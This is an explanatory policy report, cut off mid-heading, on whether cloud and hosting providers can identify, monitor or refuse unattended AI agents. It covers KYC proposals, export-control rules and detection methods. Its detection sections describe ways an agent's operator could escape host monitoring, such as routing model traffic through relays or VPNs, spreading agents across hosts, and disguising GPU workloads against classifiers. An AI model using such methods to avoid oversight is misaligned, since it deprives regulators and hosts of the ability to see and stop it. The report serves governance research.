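# Cloud and hosting providers as chokepoints for autonomous AI agents

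## What does an unattended AI agent need from a hosting company?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions and then carries them out, such as reading files, running commands, sending email or filling in web forms. Many agents work while a person watches, but an unattended agent takes many steps, sometimes over weeks, without a person reviewing each step. It has to run on a computer, which its operator usually rents from a hosting company, or host, such as DigitalOcean, Hetzner or Akamai.

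This dependence makes hosts an obvious candidate for regulation. A government could require them to know which customers run unattended agents, or to refuse accounts that agents try to open for themselves, roughly as banks must verify their customers' identities. How much such rules could achieve depends on what the agent rents, from whom, at what price, and how quickly its operator could get the same thing elsewhere.

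### The agent loop

In December 2024, Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, distinguished workflows, where programmers fix the sequence of steps in advance, from agents, where the model directs its own steps and picks its own tools. A program called the agent loop turns a model into an agent in this sense. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Its example is a user who wants an architecture diagram in a project's README, the file that introduces the project to newcomers.

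1. The loop assembles a prompt. This contains the user's request, some standing instructions, a list of the tools available (one of them runs commands on the computer) and a note of which folder the work is in.
2. The loop sends the prompt to the model.
3. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool. Here it returns a request to run a command that prints the README.
4. The loop runs the command and adds the output to the prompt.
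5. The loop sends the longer prompt back, and the model returns the next request, say a command that writes the diagram into the file. This goes on until a reply contains no tool request, only a message to the user that the diagram is in place.

The model only takes in text and produces text. Everything that affects the world happens in step 4, on whichever computer runs the loop. Bolin notes that a single user request can trigger hundreds of tool calls and that Codex resends the whole history with each call to the model, so the computer running the loop keeps the working record of the task.

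Codex in this example is attended. A person starts it, may have to approve some commands, and gets control back at the end. The same kind of program is unattended when something other than a person starts the next round and nobody approves the steps. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that began in late 2025 under the name Clawdbot, can run this way. *Your OpenClaw Agent Doesn't Sleep. Your Laptop Does*, a guide by Hall, Michels and Sekar from the host Akamai, says that by default a timer starts OpenClaw's loop every 30 minutes to check for reminders, unfinished tasks and new mail. DigitalOcean's *OpenClaw* warns customers that nobody is there to approve commands on a rented server, so they hang forever unless the operator turns off the approval prompts.

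The result can look quite independent. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes a group of such agents that a Northeastern University laboratory put on rented virtual machines. By the lab's account, the agents installed their own email software and, when the email connection crashed at 3 a.m., repaired it without being asked. The anecdotes call for some caution, because the lab's tone is playful and the agents wrote some of the text, but everything described requires only a loop, a timer and permission to run commands. "Unattended" therefore describes how someone has set a program up, and the same software on a laptop with the prompts switched on is an ordinary assistant.

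### What keeps the loop running

According to Cloudflare (2026), a coding agent needs an account with a cloud company, a way to pay and an API token before it can put an application online. The token is a secret string that proves a program may use the account. An always-on agent also needs a key for a model and a machine that stays on, according to freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*. A network connection is assumed in both sources.

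- **A computer.** A host rents it out, or the operator already owns one.
- **A model.** Either a model provider runs it and sells access over an API (an interface through which programs send requests across the internet), or the operator downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone with enough hardware can run.
- **An account.** The host opens one, and a model provider, if the agent uses one, opens another.
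- **A means of payment.** This comes from a bank or payment company. DigitalOcean's *Simple, predictable pricing* lists the major card brands, PayPal, Google Pay and Apple Pay.
- **Credentials.** Each company issues its own: the host's token for creating servers, the model provider's key, and a separate token for any messaging service through which the agent talks to people.
- **A network connection.** The host includes it with the server. At home an internet provider sells it.

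These suppliers' services overlap. Cloudflare's *Introducing Moltworker* (2026), a demonstration of OpenClaw on Cloudflare's platform, describes an arrangement in which the customer buys credit from Cloudflare and Cloudflare pays the model provider. DigitalOcean offers its own model service alongside those of OpenAI and Anthropic. An operator can get nearly everything from one company, and since April 2026 an agent can sign up on its user's behalf.

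### Three ways to rent a computer

The most common product is the virtual server. DigitalOcean's *Choosing the Right CPU Droplet Plan* defines it as a virtual machine that gets a share of a physical computer's processor, memory and disk, while supervising software keeps it separate from other customers' machines on the same computer. The customer can use it like a whole computer that stays on all the time.

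With serverless functions, the customer supplies only code. The host runs it in response to a request or on a timer, and charges for use. This suits an agent less well, because the code runs in temporary containers that lose their data when they shut down. Cloudflare's demonstration needed a paid plan, a container, separate storage for the agent's memory and a connection to a model, and Cloudflare called it a proof of concept, not a product.

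GPU rental provides the graphics processors that run large language models at a usable speed. The customer signs up, picks a GPU and a region, and attaches the software. Runpod's *GPU Cloud* promises a working machine in under 30 seconds and billing by the second.

### Three setups and what they cost

In the API setup, the loop runs on a small rented server and calls a model provider for every decision. Hall and colleagues recommend Akamai's smallest plan and call a GPU overkill, since the model provider does the heavy computing. DigitalOcean suggests 2 processors and 4 GB of memory for personal use. It tells customers who find this expensive that servers start at $12 a month, but in April 2026 that was its list price for 2 GB, and 4 GB cost $24.

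Server prices have been rising. DigitalOcean's *Droplet Pricing*, as of November 2026, lists a newer scheme that charges for each component. Under it, a server with 2 shared processors, 4 GB of memory and a 30 GB disk costs about $0.052 an hour, or $38 over a 730-hour month. webhosting.today's *Hetzner's price increases reached 209%* (2026) reported that the cheapest 4 GB server at the German host Hetzner went from €3.99 to €5.49 in June. By September, the software developer Schmalbach found that Hetzner had marked that plan unavailable, which left a €19.99 server as the next 4 GB option in its regular range. Hetzner had attributed an earlier round of increases, in April, to the cost of operations and new hardware. Such a jump hurts a business with a thousand servers, but a server for one agent is still a small expense.

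In the API setup, the model provider charges for the text that goes in and out, on top of the rent, so the total bill depends on how busy the agent is. The loop resends its history at every step, so the computation for a long task would grow with the square of the task's length. Bolin explains that reusing the work already done on the repeated part makes the growth roughly linear.

In the rented-model setup, the loop and an open-weight model both run on rented GPUs, so the agent doesn't need a model provider. The price depends mostly on memory, because the model's parameters have to fit on the card. A model with 30 billion parameters at half a byte each needs 15 GB, which fits on a 24 GB card with some room for the text in progress. At two bytes each, the same model needs 60 GB and therefore an 80 GB card. Runpod's *GPU Cloud Pricing* of November 2026 lists a 24 GB card at $0.27 an hour,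 about $197 a month. The cheapest 80 GB card costs $2.09 an hour on Runpod's Secure Cloud, about $1,526 a month, or from $1.19 an hour on its Community Cloud, about $869 a month. A model with a trillion parameters would need 500 GB even at half a byte each, more than any single card Runpod offers. DigitalOcean rents eight Nvidia H100 cards together, with 640 GB in total, for $35.28 an hour, about $25,750 a month.

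An agent that is idle most of the time can cost less to run on serverless pricing. Runpod's serverless price for a 24 GB card is $0.75 an hour, nearly three times the $0.27 dedicated rate, but the customer pays only while the card is working. If a timer starts the agent every half hour and each round keeps the model busy for five minutes, the card costs about $91 a month, not counting the time it takes to load the model.

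In the local setup, the loop and the model both run on hardware the operator owns. *Awesome OpenClaw*, a community guide (rohitg00, 2026), recommends 16 to 24 GB of memory and a graphics card with 12 to 24 GB for running a model on the same machine as the loop. Cloudflare described large numbers of people buying Mac minis, Apple's small desktop computers, to run OpenClaw in January 2026. Many of those machines presumably ran only the loop and used a model provider's model remotely, a mixed setup that requires a model provider but no hosting company.

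| Setup | Hardware | Monthly price | Companies that could cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| API setup | Virtual server, 2 to 4 GB memory, no GPU | $12 to $24 (DigitalOcean, April 2026); about $38 for 4 GB under the newer scheme (DigitalOcean, November 2026); model charges extra | Host, model provider |
| Rented-model setup, smaller model | One 24 GB GPU | About $197 (Runpod, November 2026) | Host |
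| Rented-model setup, mid-sized model | One 80 GB GPU | About $869 to $1,526 (Runpod, November 2026) | Host |
| Rented-model setup, very large model | Eight H100 GPUs | About $25,750 (DigitalOcean, November 2026) | Host |
| Local setup | Own computer, 16 to 24 GB memory, GPU with 12 to 24 GB | No rent; purchase and electricity | Internet provider |

### What would make a host a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a place in a supply chain where control over a few companies gives control over the whole activity. This requires that there are few suppliers, that customers have no easy substitute, and that suppliers can both see the activity and refuse to serve it. Suppliers that can't see the activity will turn away the wrong customers, and if there are many suppliers, a customer refused by one will go to another.

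Small virtual servers seem to have too many suppliers to be a promising chokepoint. The budget category of rohitg00's guide alone lists eleven companies. A law binding every host in a country could make them act together, but it would not reach hosts abroad.

Switching hosts is also easy. Bau Lab's agents keep their instructions, personality and long-term memory in plain text files, and Akamai's recipe builds a new server with a single command. An operator who lost an account but kept a copy of the files would in most cases need only a new account elsewhere and perhaps an hour. Switching gets harder further down the table, since an operator cannot simply move a trillion-parameter model to a desktop computer.

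### Four duties a host could have

The idea of making hosts answerable for agents covers at least four separate obligations. They would mean quite different work on an ordinary day.

An identification duty would require a host to verify the identity of every customer, including those with no interest in AI. Banks call this know-your-customer, or KYC. Before filling an order for a $12 server, the host would have to obtain evidence such as an identity document or a company registration, check it against an independent record, and keep the result on file. The payment checks that DigitalOcean describes are much lighter. It may place a temporary hold, typically of a dollar, on a new card to confirm that the bank issued it, and it may charge newer customers early for GPU servers as a precaution against abuse. Both steps test whether the card works without establishing who is using it.

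Under a declaration duty, the host would have to find out and record which customers run unattended agents. It would ask on the order form, and customers who said yes would also have to state what the agent is for and who its principal is, meaning the person or organisation that it acts for and that is responsible for it. Someone would have to keep the record current, because a customer can later run an agent on a server that first held a website. The host can sometimes tell from the order itself, as when a customer picks DigitalOcean's ready-made OpenClaw server, but not when a customer orders a blank server and installs OpenClaw afterwards.

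A refusal duty is narrower and concerns accounts that agents open. The host could still accept a delegated account, which an agent opens with authorisation from an identified principal, but would have to refuse a self-opened account, which no identified principal has authorised. The signup system would check for evidence that a known person or organisation had given permission, and reject applications without it.

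The response duty begins only when a victim or another company sends a warning, or a court issues an order, and the host must suspend the agent or preserve its records. On most days no such message would arrive, and the host would need only to have someone available who reads the abuse mailbox, can match an internet address and a time to a customer, and knows how to stop a machine without wiping it. Stopping an agent the wrong way could destroy records that the host had been ordered to keep. A DigitalOcean server's disk stays reserved when the server is powered off, but a temporary Cloudflare container loses its contents when it is deleted, unless the customer has attached separate storage.

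## What must cloud companies already know about their customers, and what has been proposed?

Most proposals for customer checks at hosts came from concern about training, in which a developer runs thousands of GPUs for weeks or months to build a model. Several of the resulting rules apply only to very large customers, so they may not cover an unattended agent, which needs far less computing.

### Proposals written for large training runs

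Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, two AI policy researchers, made an early case for extending banks' KYC checks to computing in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They were partly responding to a gap in US export controls, which could stop a Chinese company from buying advanced chips but often not from renting the same chips over the internet. They wanted the government to make hosts verify the identities of their largest customers, keep records and report high-risk customers. They thought this would be more precise than controlling chip sales, since a host can limit how much computing a customer gets and cut the customer off at any time, while a chip is much harder to take back after a sale.

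The checks would start only above a threshold of computing power, which the government would adjust over time. The aim was to catch the development of the most capable models without affecting other customers. Banks, by contrast, verify even the holder of a nearly empty account. Exempting small customers matters little for training, because nobody can train a leading model on a handful of cheap servers. But the exemption leaves out nearly every customer of interest if the concern is unattended agents.

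*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) proposes four roles for hosts. As a securer, a host protects its own infrastructure and its customers' models from theft and attack. As a record keeper, it keeps information about customers and their use of computing that policymakers can draw on. As a verifier, it checks customers' activities, for instance whether a developer that reported no large training run is conducting one. As an enforcer, it acts against customers who break the rules, for example by suspending their access.

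This paper also focuses on large models, and its case study is Executive Order 14110, President Biden's October 2023 order on AI. It discusses inference, or running a finished model, mainly as work that a host should be able to distinguish from large-scale training. Recognising an agent is a separate and harder problem. The record keeper's role is close to an identification duty, and the enforcer's overlaps with a response duty. A verifier could in principle check what customers declare about their agents. None of the roles covers software that fills in a signup form for itself.

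California's legislature took the same approach in SB 1047, which would have required operators of computing clusters to identify customers renting enough computing power to train a very large model. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

### The 2024 proposal to identify foreign customers

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have covered much cheaper services too. The rule was based on two executive orders. President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 in January 2021 because foreign hackers were renting American servers, launching attacks from them and moving elsewhere before investigators could obtain the records. The order required Commerce to propose rules under which American hosts would verify their foreign customers. Executive Order 14110 added instructions on foreign resellers and on reports about AI training.

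The proposal covered infrastructure as a service, meaning rented processing, storage or networking on which customers can run software they choose. It set no minimum size and included free trials, so it would have applied to a $12 server for an API setup as well as a large GPU cluster.

Each American host would have needed a written customer identification program. For an order for one small server, it would have worked roughly like this:

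1. The host finds out whether the customer is a US person, which includes American citizens and companies. It does the same for the people who ultimately own or control a corporate customer.
2. If any of them is foreign, the host collects a name, an address, the means and source of payment, an email address and a telephone number. It also records the internet addresses from which the customer uses the account.
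3. The host verifies the identity, with documents or by another method set out in its program.
4. If verification fails, the host follows its written procedure for refusing, restricting or closing the account.
5. The host keeps the records for two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it.

American customers would have had to complete only step 1. Much of the rule's value therefore depended on how hard it was to pass as an American, and hosts had considerable freedom in how they checked. An agent with no identified principal would have had difficulty with step 3 if it admitted to being foreign, or if the host asked for good evidence that it wasn't. In effect, hosts would have had a partial duty to refuse such agents, although Commerce was thinking about hackers.

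The proposal treated foreign resellers as a likely way around the checks. An American host could have supplied a foreign reseller only if the reseller ran its own identification program, and the host would have had to be able to give Commerce a copy. A host that learned of serious failures at a reseller would have had to report them and, if the reseller did not fix them, end the relationship.

Commerce would also have been able to exempt a host from the identification requirements if the host ran a satisfactory program for detecting and deterring abuse. The theory was that stopping harmful activity may do as much good as knowing customers' names.

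The proposal would also have required a host to report, within 15 days, any foreign customer it knew was training a large model that could be used in cyberattacks. Commerce was to define which models counted. Executive Order 14110 had provisionally covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations on a very large cluster.

Commerce took comments until 29 April 2024. On 20 January 2025 President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which removed the explicit instruction on resellers and the basis for the training reports. He left his own 2021 order in place, so Commerce could still have gone ahead with the identification program. It does not appear to have issued a final rule, and hosts have no duty to follow a proposed one.

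### The rule of November 2026

The customer checks that did become US law work through the sale of chips. They are in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. An interim final rule is binding while the agency is still collecting comments on it. The Bureau's web page *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* dates the rule's publication to 19 November 2026. The rule took effect the same day and comments are open until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

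The rule targets the gap that concerned Egan and Heim. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how companies headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced AI chips but apparently could rent time on them in other countries. Data centres sprang up in Southeast Asia to serve these companies. Under the new rule, exporters of advanced chips, or of servers containing them, need a licence if they know that the receiving data centre provides or will provide a large amount of computing to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

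Suppose that a manufacturer wants to sell GPU servers to a data centre in Norway.

1. The manufacturer asks the data centre about its KYC checks. It needs to learn whether people or companies from the listed countries own or control any of the data centre's customers, directly or indirectly.
2. To answer, the data centre must have put similar questions to its own customers.
3. If the answers show that covered companies get more computing than the threshold allows, the manufacturer must apply for a licence. The Bureau decides case by case.
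4. If the data centre won't answer or can't, the manufacturer has a red flag. Unless it resolves the doubt before shipping, the law presumes that it knew about the prohibited use, and it needs a licence.
5. If the sale can go ahead without a licence, the manufacturer must still warn the data centre that a later change to a restricted use will need the Bureau's authorisation.

If only sellers who know about a forbidden use need a licence, a seller is better off not asking. The presumption in Step 4 removes that advantage. It also gives the data centre a reason to cooperate, since staying silent may mean it doesn't get its next delivery. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the result as layered KYC requirements.

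National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the rule also covers access provided through an intermediary. A data centre that sells all its capacity to one reseller in Singapore, for example, would need to find out whom the reseller supplies. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle a host to that information.

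The obligation also continues after the sale. If the Norwegian data centre has no covered customers when it buys the servers but takes on a large one two years later, it must get authorisation for the change of use. Data centres that already served covered companies above the threshold when the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

In a January 2026 rule on chip exports, the Bureau of Industry and Security also used its power over chips to make others carry out KYC checks. Applicants for certain licences had to show that the recipient would screen its customers rigorously to prevent unauthorised remote access. They also had to list remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and North Korea.

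### How much computing the threshold allows

The November rule sets its threshold at 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure of a chip's maximum speed that accounts for the size of the numbers it works with. According to National Law Review, TPP is twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, times the length of the numbers in bits. The rate is doubled because each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations: multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total.

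Nvidia's H100 can do about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. TPP counts in trillions, so its score is 989.5 × 16, or about 15,832. A data centre reaches the threshold at

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s.

Lawyers writing in National Law Review estimated the figure of 15,832 from the manufacturer's performance claims. They calculate that 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips would also exceed the limit. The Bureau's rule gives no such conversions.

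The 758-chip limit applies to the total for all of a data centre's covered customers, and linked data centres count as one. A host with 800 Chinese customers who rent one H100 each would be over the limit. To check whether it is within the limit, a host abroad may need to ask about ownership even when a customer wants a single GPU. The rule could therefore lead to identity checks on customers who are individually far below the limit.

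The November rule has large gaps, however. The lawyers in National Law Review point out that chips in an American data centre have never left the country, so the rule's text does not cover computing that a Chinese company rents there. The 2024 proposal would have covered that customer. The November rule also does not affect a host that rents out only servers without advanced chips, since such a host has no controlled deliveries to lose. The questions mostly concern who owns the customer and how much computing it gets. A host has to look into the customer's purpose in special cases, such as the exclusion for commercial recommender systems (which choose products or posts to show people), but it never has to find out whether a person is supervising the software.

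### The bills in Congress

The Bureau may not have had the authority to issue this rule. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Bureau used to advise cloud companies that its regulations didn't cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The Bureau now says that part of its 2023 rules already restricted some of these rentals. Morrison Foerster calls the Bureau's claims about earlier deployments contestable.

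The Remote Access Security Act would settle the matter by adding remote access to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind most of these controls. When the Senate version appeared in December 2025, Senator McCormick's office (2025) said the 2018 statute did not explicitly address remote access. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, was still arguing in June 2026 that the Bureau had no authority to require a licence when someone trains a model on American chips from abroad. Five months later the Bureau imposed such a requirement anyway. The Bureau had itself pushed for the bill, apparently because it believed it needed a change in the law, and a company that challenges the rule in court will presumably bring that up.

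The House of Representatives passed an earlier version of the bill in September 2024, but it died when that Congress ended. Li reports in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* that the House passed the current version by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026. On 18 November, WilmerHale still described the bill as proposed. If the Senate does not act before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to start again.

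The bill would make little difference for unattended agents. It would extend existing export controls to remote use of items already controlled, and a small server without a GPU is not normally one of them. Even if the bill became law, the government would need another legal basis to make hosts check a customer who rents such a server.

### Rules in India and China

India has a rule that covers small servers. On 28 April 2022 the government's cybersecurity agency, the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), issued directions for data centres, cloud companies, virtual server providers and VPN companies, which route customers' internet traffic through their own servers, often to hide where the customers are. These businesses must record each customer's validated name, address and telephone number, and the email and internet addresses the customer signed up with. They must also record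 the period of hire, the internet addresses they assign to the customer, who owns a corporate customer and why the customer is hiring the service. They must keep these records for at least five years after the customer leaves.

The directions set no threshold of computing power and make no exception for Indian customers. They impose a nearly full identification duty. The required entry for the customer's purpose comes closer to a declaration duty than anything else in these rules, but a vague answer could satisfy it. Someone who rents a server for an unattended agent could truthfully write "software development". The host doesn't have to ask whether a person approves the agent's actions or on whose behalf it acts.

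Parts of the industry objected, and CERT-In gave hosts and VPN companies until 25 September 2022 to start validating customer details. ExpressVPN, Surfshark and NordVPN announced in June 2022 that they would remove their servers from India instead. ExpressVPN kept offering customers Indian internet addresses through servers in Singapore and the United Kingdom. In January 2025 TechCrunch reported that Apple and Google had removed several VPN apps from their Indian stores after government orders, which suggests that the authorities had trouble reaching companies without servers in the country.

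VPN companies are unusual because many of them sell privacy as their main product and had promised to keep no records. An ordinary host loses less by asking customers for their names, and the large cloud companies stayed in India. Still, ExpressVPN's arrangement shows that customers may lose little when a company moves its servers abroad. An agent that calls a model provider over the internet would run almost as well on a server in Singapore as on one in Mumbai.

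China has gone further with its Cybersecurity Law, which since 2017 has required companies that provide internet access, domain registration and certain other online services to obtain customers' real identities and refuse service to anyone who doesn't provide them. Hosts such as Alibaba Cloud carry out real-name checks before a customer can use a server in mainland China. An account that an AI agent opens for itself should fail such a check unless the agent uses somebody else's identity.

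### How far agents fall below the thresholds

The table compares the November threshold with the setups that an agent's operator might rent, assuming that all the GPUs are H100s.

| What the customer rents | H100s | TPP | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| API setup | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Rented-model setup, mid-sized model | 1 | 15,832 | 0.13% |
| Rented-model setup, very large model | 8 | 126,656 | 1.1% |
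| Smallest number over the threshold | 758 | 12,000,656 | 100% |

The 95 servers needed to cross the threshold would cost about $2.4 million a month at DigitalOcean's November 2026 price for a server with eight H100s. That is roughly 100,000 times the rent of a small server for an API setup.

Even a very large group of agents would fit under the threshold. An operator with 757 H100s, one short of the threshold, could run a mid-sized model on each. If each agent keeps a chip busy for five minutes in every half hour, one chip can serve six agents in turn and the cluster can serve about 4,500. The real number would probably be much higher, because a GPU can work on requests from several agents at once. This assumes the operator is a company from one of the listed countries, since the November rule has no limit for anyone else.

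The training threshold in Executive Order 14110, 10^26 operations, was even further above what an agent would use. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). An agent that put ten million tokens a day through a model with 30 billion parameters would use about 6 × 10^17 operations a day. It would take more than 450,000 years to reach 10^26, and those operations still wouldn't count because the threshold applied to training.

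Regulators could lower the thresholds, and to some extent they have. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and its successor never enforced, would have allowed each customer 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s. The November figure is less than half of that. It would have to fall by a factor of about 95 to cover a single server with eight H100s, and at that level hosts would also have to check many universities and start-ups. Even a threshold of one GPU would miss the API setup. A rule meant to cover that setup needs a trigger other than computing power, such as the opening of an account.

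### Which of the four duties the law contains

India and China require hosts to identify their customers. The United States has no general requirement, assuming that the 2024 proposal has gone no further. American sanctions law forbids hosts to serve listed people and companies, and many hosts check customers' names against the government's lists, but that doesn't establish whether a customer gave a real name. The November rule puts pressure on hosts outside the United States to learn who owns their GPU customers, a limited form of identification that the Bureau enforces through the supply of chips.

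None of these rules requires customers to declare unattended agents. India already requires hosts to record each customer's purpose, and CERT-In could fairly easily turn this into such a requirement by telling hosts to ask a more specific question.

No rule explicitly requires hosts to refuse accounts that AI agents open for themselves, either. Strict identity rules can have a similar effect, since a host that must verify a name has to turn away an applicant without one. But these rules don't distinguish an account an agent opens for itself from one it opens on its principal's behalf. An agent using its principal's passport with permission would look the same to the host as an agent using a stolen passport, provided the document passed the check.

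The response duty has the firmest basis in existing law. Under the US Stored Communications Act, a government agency can require a provider to preserve records for 90 days while the agency seeks a court order, and can renew the request for another 90. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires hosts to let people report illegal content. In India, CERT-In can order hosts to provide information or assistance after a cyber incident. These rules apply whether or not an agent is involved. They were not designed for programs that act around the clock, and a preservation request does not require a host to stop any activity.

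If the US government wanted hosts to know about unattended agents, the unfinished 2024 proposal would be a better starting point than the November rule because it already covered small servers. Commerce would have to extend it to American customers and add a question about what the server is for. That would probably require a new statute, since the 2021 order deals only with foreigners.

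## Can a host tell an unattended agent from ordinary automation?

A host could ask its customers whether they run unattended agents, but some would lie or ignore the question. To find those agents itself, the host would have to distinguish them from other software that runs unattended. The table compares an agent in the API setup with four common programs, as seen from outside the customer's server.

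| Program | When it runs | Connections from the server | Calls a language model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unattended agent | All day or on a timer | Model provider, plus whatever the task needs | Yes |
| Scheduled job, such as a backup | On a timer | One or two fixed services | Rarely |
| Web scraper | On a timer or all day | Many websites | Sometimes, to extract facts from pages |
| Trading script | While the market is open | An exchange and a news feed | Sometimes, to read the news |
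| Chatbot backend | All day | Its users and a model provider | Yes |

No row is unique to the agent. A trading script might send each headline to a model, ask whether the news is good or bad, and buy or sell by a fixed rule. It calls a model and spends money without supervision, but it is a workflow in Anthropic's sense because a programmer chose the steps. If the model chose the steps instead, the host could see the same connections.

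*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) divides what an observer can record about a program into behaviour (the processes it starts, the number and timing of its connections) and identity (the names of the software and of the services it contacts). Two programs are "behavioural twins" if they have the same behaviour but different identities. A detector that uses only behaviour must classify both the same way, so if one is an agent and the other isn't, it either misses the agent or wrongly flags its twin.

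The study tested 12 synthetic agents, 3 other AI components and 9 ordinary workloads on one Windows workstation, running each five times. Two rules based only on behaviour flagged every twin. The study's own detector, which also checks whether the remote service is a known model provider, flagged no twins and found every agent in most runs. But it runs inside the machine, where it can see that the program connecting to the model also starts command shells. A host that stays out of its customers' servers can see only that something there connects to a model, which is equally true of a chatbot.

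### What a host can see without opening the server

*Governing Through the Cloud*, by Heim and colleagues, lists what hosts collect, based on privacy policies and interviews with six hosts. Hosts have customer and billing details, and they measure power use and network traffic to keep their data centres working. Some also record how busy each processor and its memory are. They don't normally look at customers' code or data. On an ordinary virtual server, the barrier is mostly contractual. The host runs the supervising software and could look, but the terms of service allow this only to keep the system working or when the law compels it.

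Billing is the hardest of these signals to fake, because customers have to rent what they use. In the API setup, billing records show a small server that could equally host a website. In the rented-model setup, they show the GPU type and hours, which limit the model's size but don't reveal its purpose. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates billing records as usable for monitoring today. But each host has records only for its own customers, so an operator who spreads agents across five hosts looks like a small customer to each.

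### GPU load

A host can learn quite a lot from how hard the GPU works in the rented-model setup, but there is no GPU to watch in the API setup. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took readings once a second from nine standard counters, including power draw, temperature and memory use, across 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work as training.

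In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200, so software could not falsify the readings. Their classifier used five-second recordings to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, on models that were not in its training data.

Neither experiment had a category for agents. A host could use the methods to detect that a customer's GPU is running a trained model, but not whether the model is running an agent loop, answering customer-service questions or translating documents, because the GPU does the same kind of work for all three. The timing of that work might help a little, but five busy minutes in every half hour would fit both an agent on a timer and a job that summarises new support tickets twice an hour.

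Customers can also disguise their work. Rahman and Tajdari tried 20 families of tricks for making training look like something else to a classifier. The detection rate fell to between 43% and 87% against the hardest tricks, which were designed with knowledge of the classifier's internals, when the classifier had not trained on them. Those disguises usually slow training down. An operator who wants to hide an agent among other inference customers has little to disguise.

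### Where the traffic goes

In the API setup, the best clue is where the server connects. Encryption hides the content of a request to a model provider, but the host still sees the internet address, the time and the amount of data. Some providers have their own address ranges, so a host could compile a list and automatically check connections against it. Canale and Soulis publish a catalogue with 184 entries for model services.

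The list would miss many customers who aren't trying to hide. Some model providers use content-delivery networks, which serve thousands of unrelated sites from the same addresses. The server's name often travels unencrypted at the start of a connection, but a newer standard called Encrypted Client Hello hides it. Amazon and Microsoft resell models through their own clouds, under a web address specific to the customer. Aggregators such as OpenRouter offer hundreds of models through one service, so the host may learn that a customer uses a model but not which company provides it.

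A user can easily hide an agent's connection to its model provider by sending requests through a relay, a server that forwards them under any name its owner chooses. Canale and Soulis note that most agent software lets the user do this by changing a single setting. The host then sees encrypted traffic to an unfamiliar website. If the agent used a VPN, the host would see a single destination for all its traffic.

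In the rented-model setup, the host has no traffic to a model provider to look for. It might notice a download of many gigabytes when the customer installs the model. After that, it sees only the agent's connections to outside services such as websites and mail servers, which look like those of a scraper or a mail program.

### When the traffic flows

Several experiments have extracted detailed information from encrypted traffic. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded only the size, direction and timing of packets. From 60,000 exchanges, they could identify with 97.7% accuracy which of ten models was answering, and with about 77% accuracy which of six kinds of prompt the user had sent. They could also identify, with up to 90.7% accuracy, which of ten kinds of task a team of agents was working on.

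The classifier behind these figures chose from a fixed list of answers that didn't include "not an agent," and it received each exchange already separated from other traffic. A host would instead see a continuous stream of traffic from each server, and the servers could be running any software.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, identified with 86.7% accuracy which of 50 agents a person was using, and their method still worked fairly well when they added agents that were not in its training data. But they observed the connection between the user and the agent, and an unattended agent may have no user connected for days.

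Upload-heavy traffic could be another clue, because an agent loop resends its history at every step and so may upload much more than it downloads. *Verifiable Agentic Traffic Class* (2026) cites figures from Cisco, the network equipment company, showing that 9% of agent sessions were unusually heavy on uploads, against 0.5% of the comparison traffic. If that holds generally, more than nine in ten agent sessions would not stand out by this measure. In the paper's own test, which simulated 60 sessions of each kind on a single machine, the figures were 6.7% and zero. A chatbot backend also resends the conversation with every message, so its traffic may look similar to an agent's.

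Websites are better placed than hosts to tell an agent from ordinary automation. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) reports that a simple classifier distinguished six types of web agent, human visitors and traditional crawlers with 100% accuracy in its experimental setup. The classifier used request headers and visitors' interactions with the page, which the website receives in readable form but the agent's host does not. However, *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) calls it unclear whether agents show patterns distinct from those of ordinary bots, and notes that a plain script can use agent tools to pose as an agent.

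Uptime is the least useful signal. In the API setup, an agent's server stays on all month, as most rented servers do. In the rented-model setup, keeping a GPU on for weeks is more unusual because it is expensive, but a company that serves a chatbot would do it too.

### What confidential computing hides

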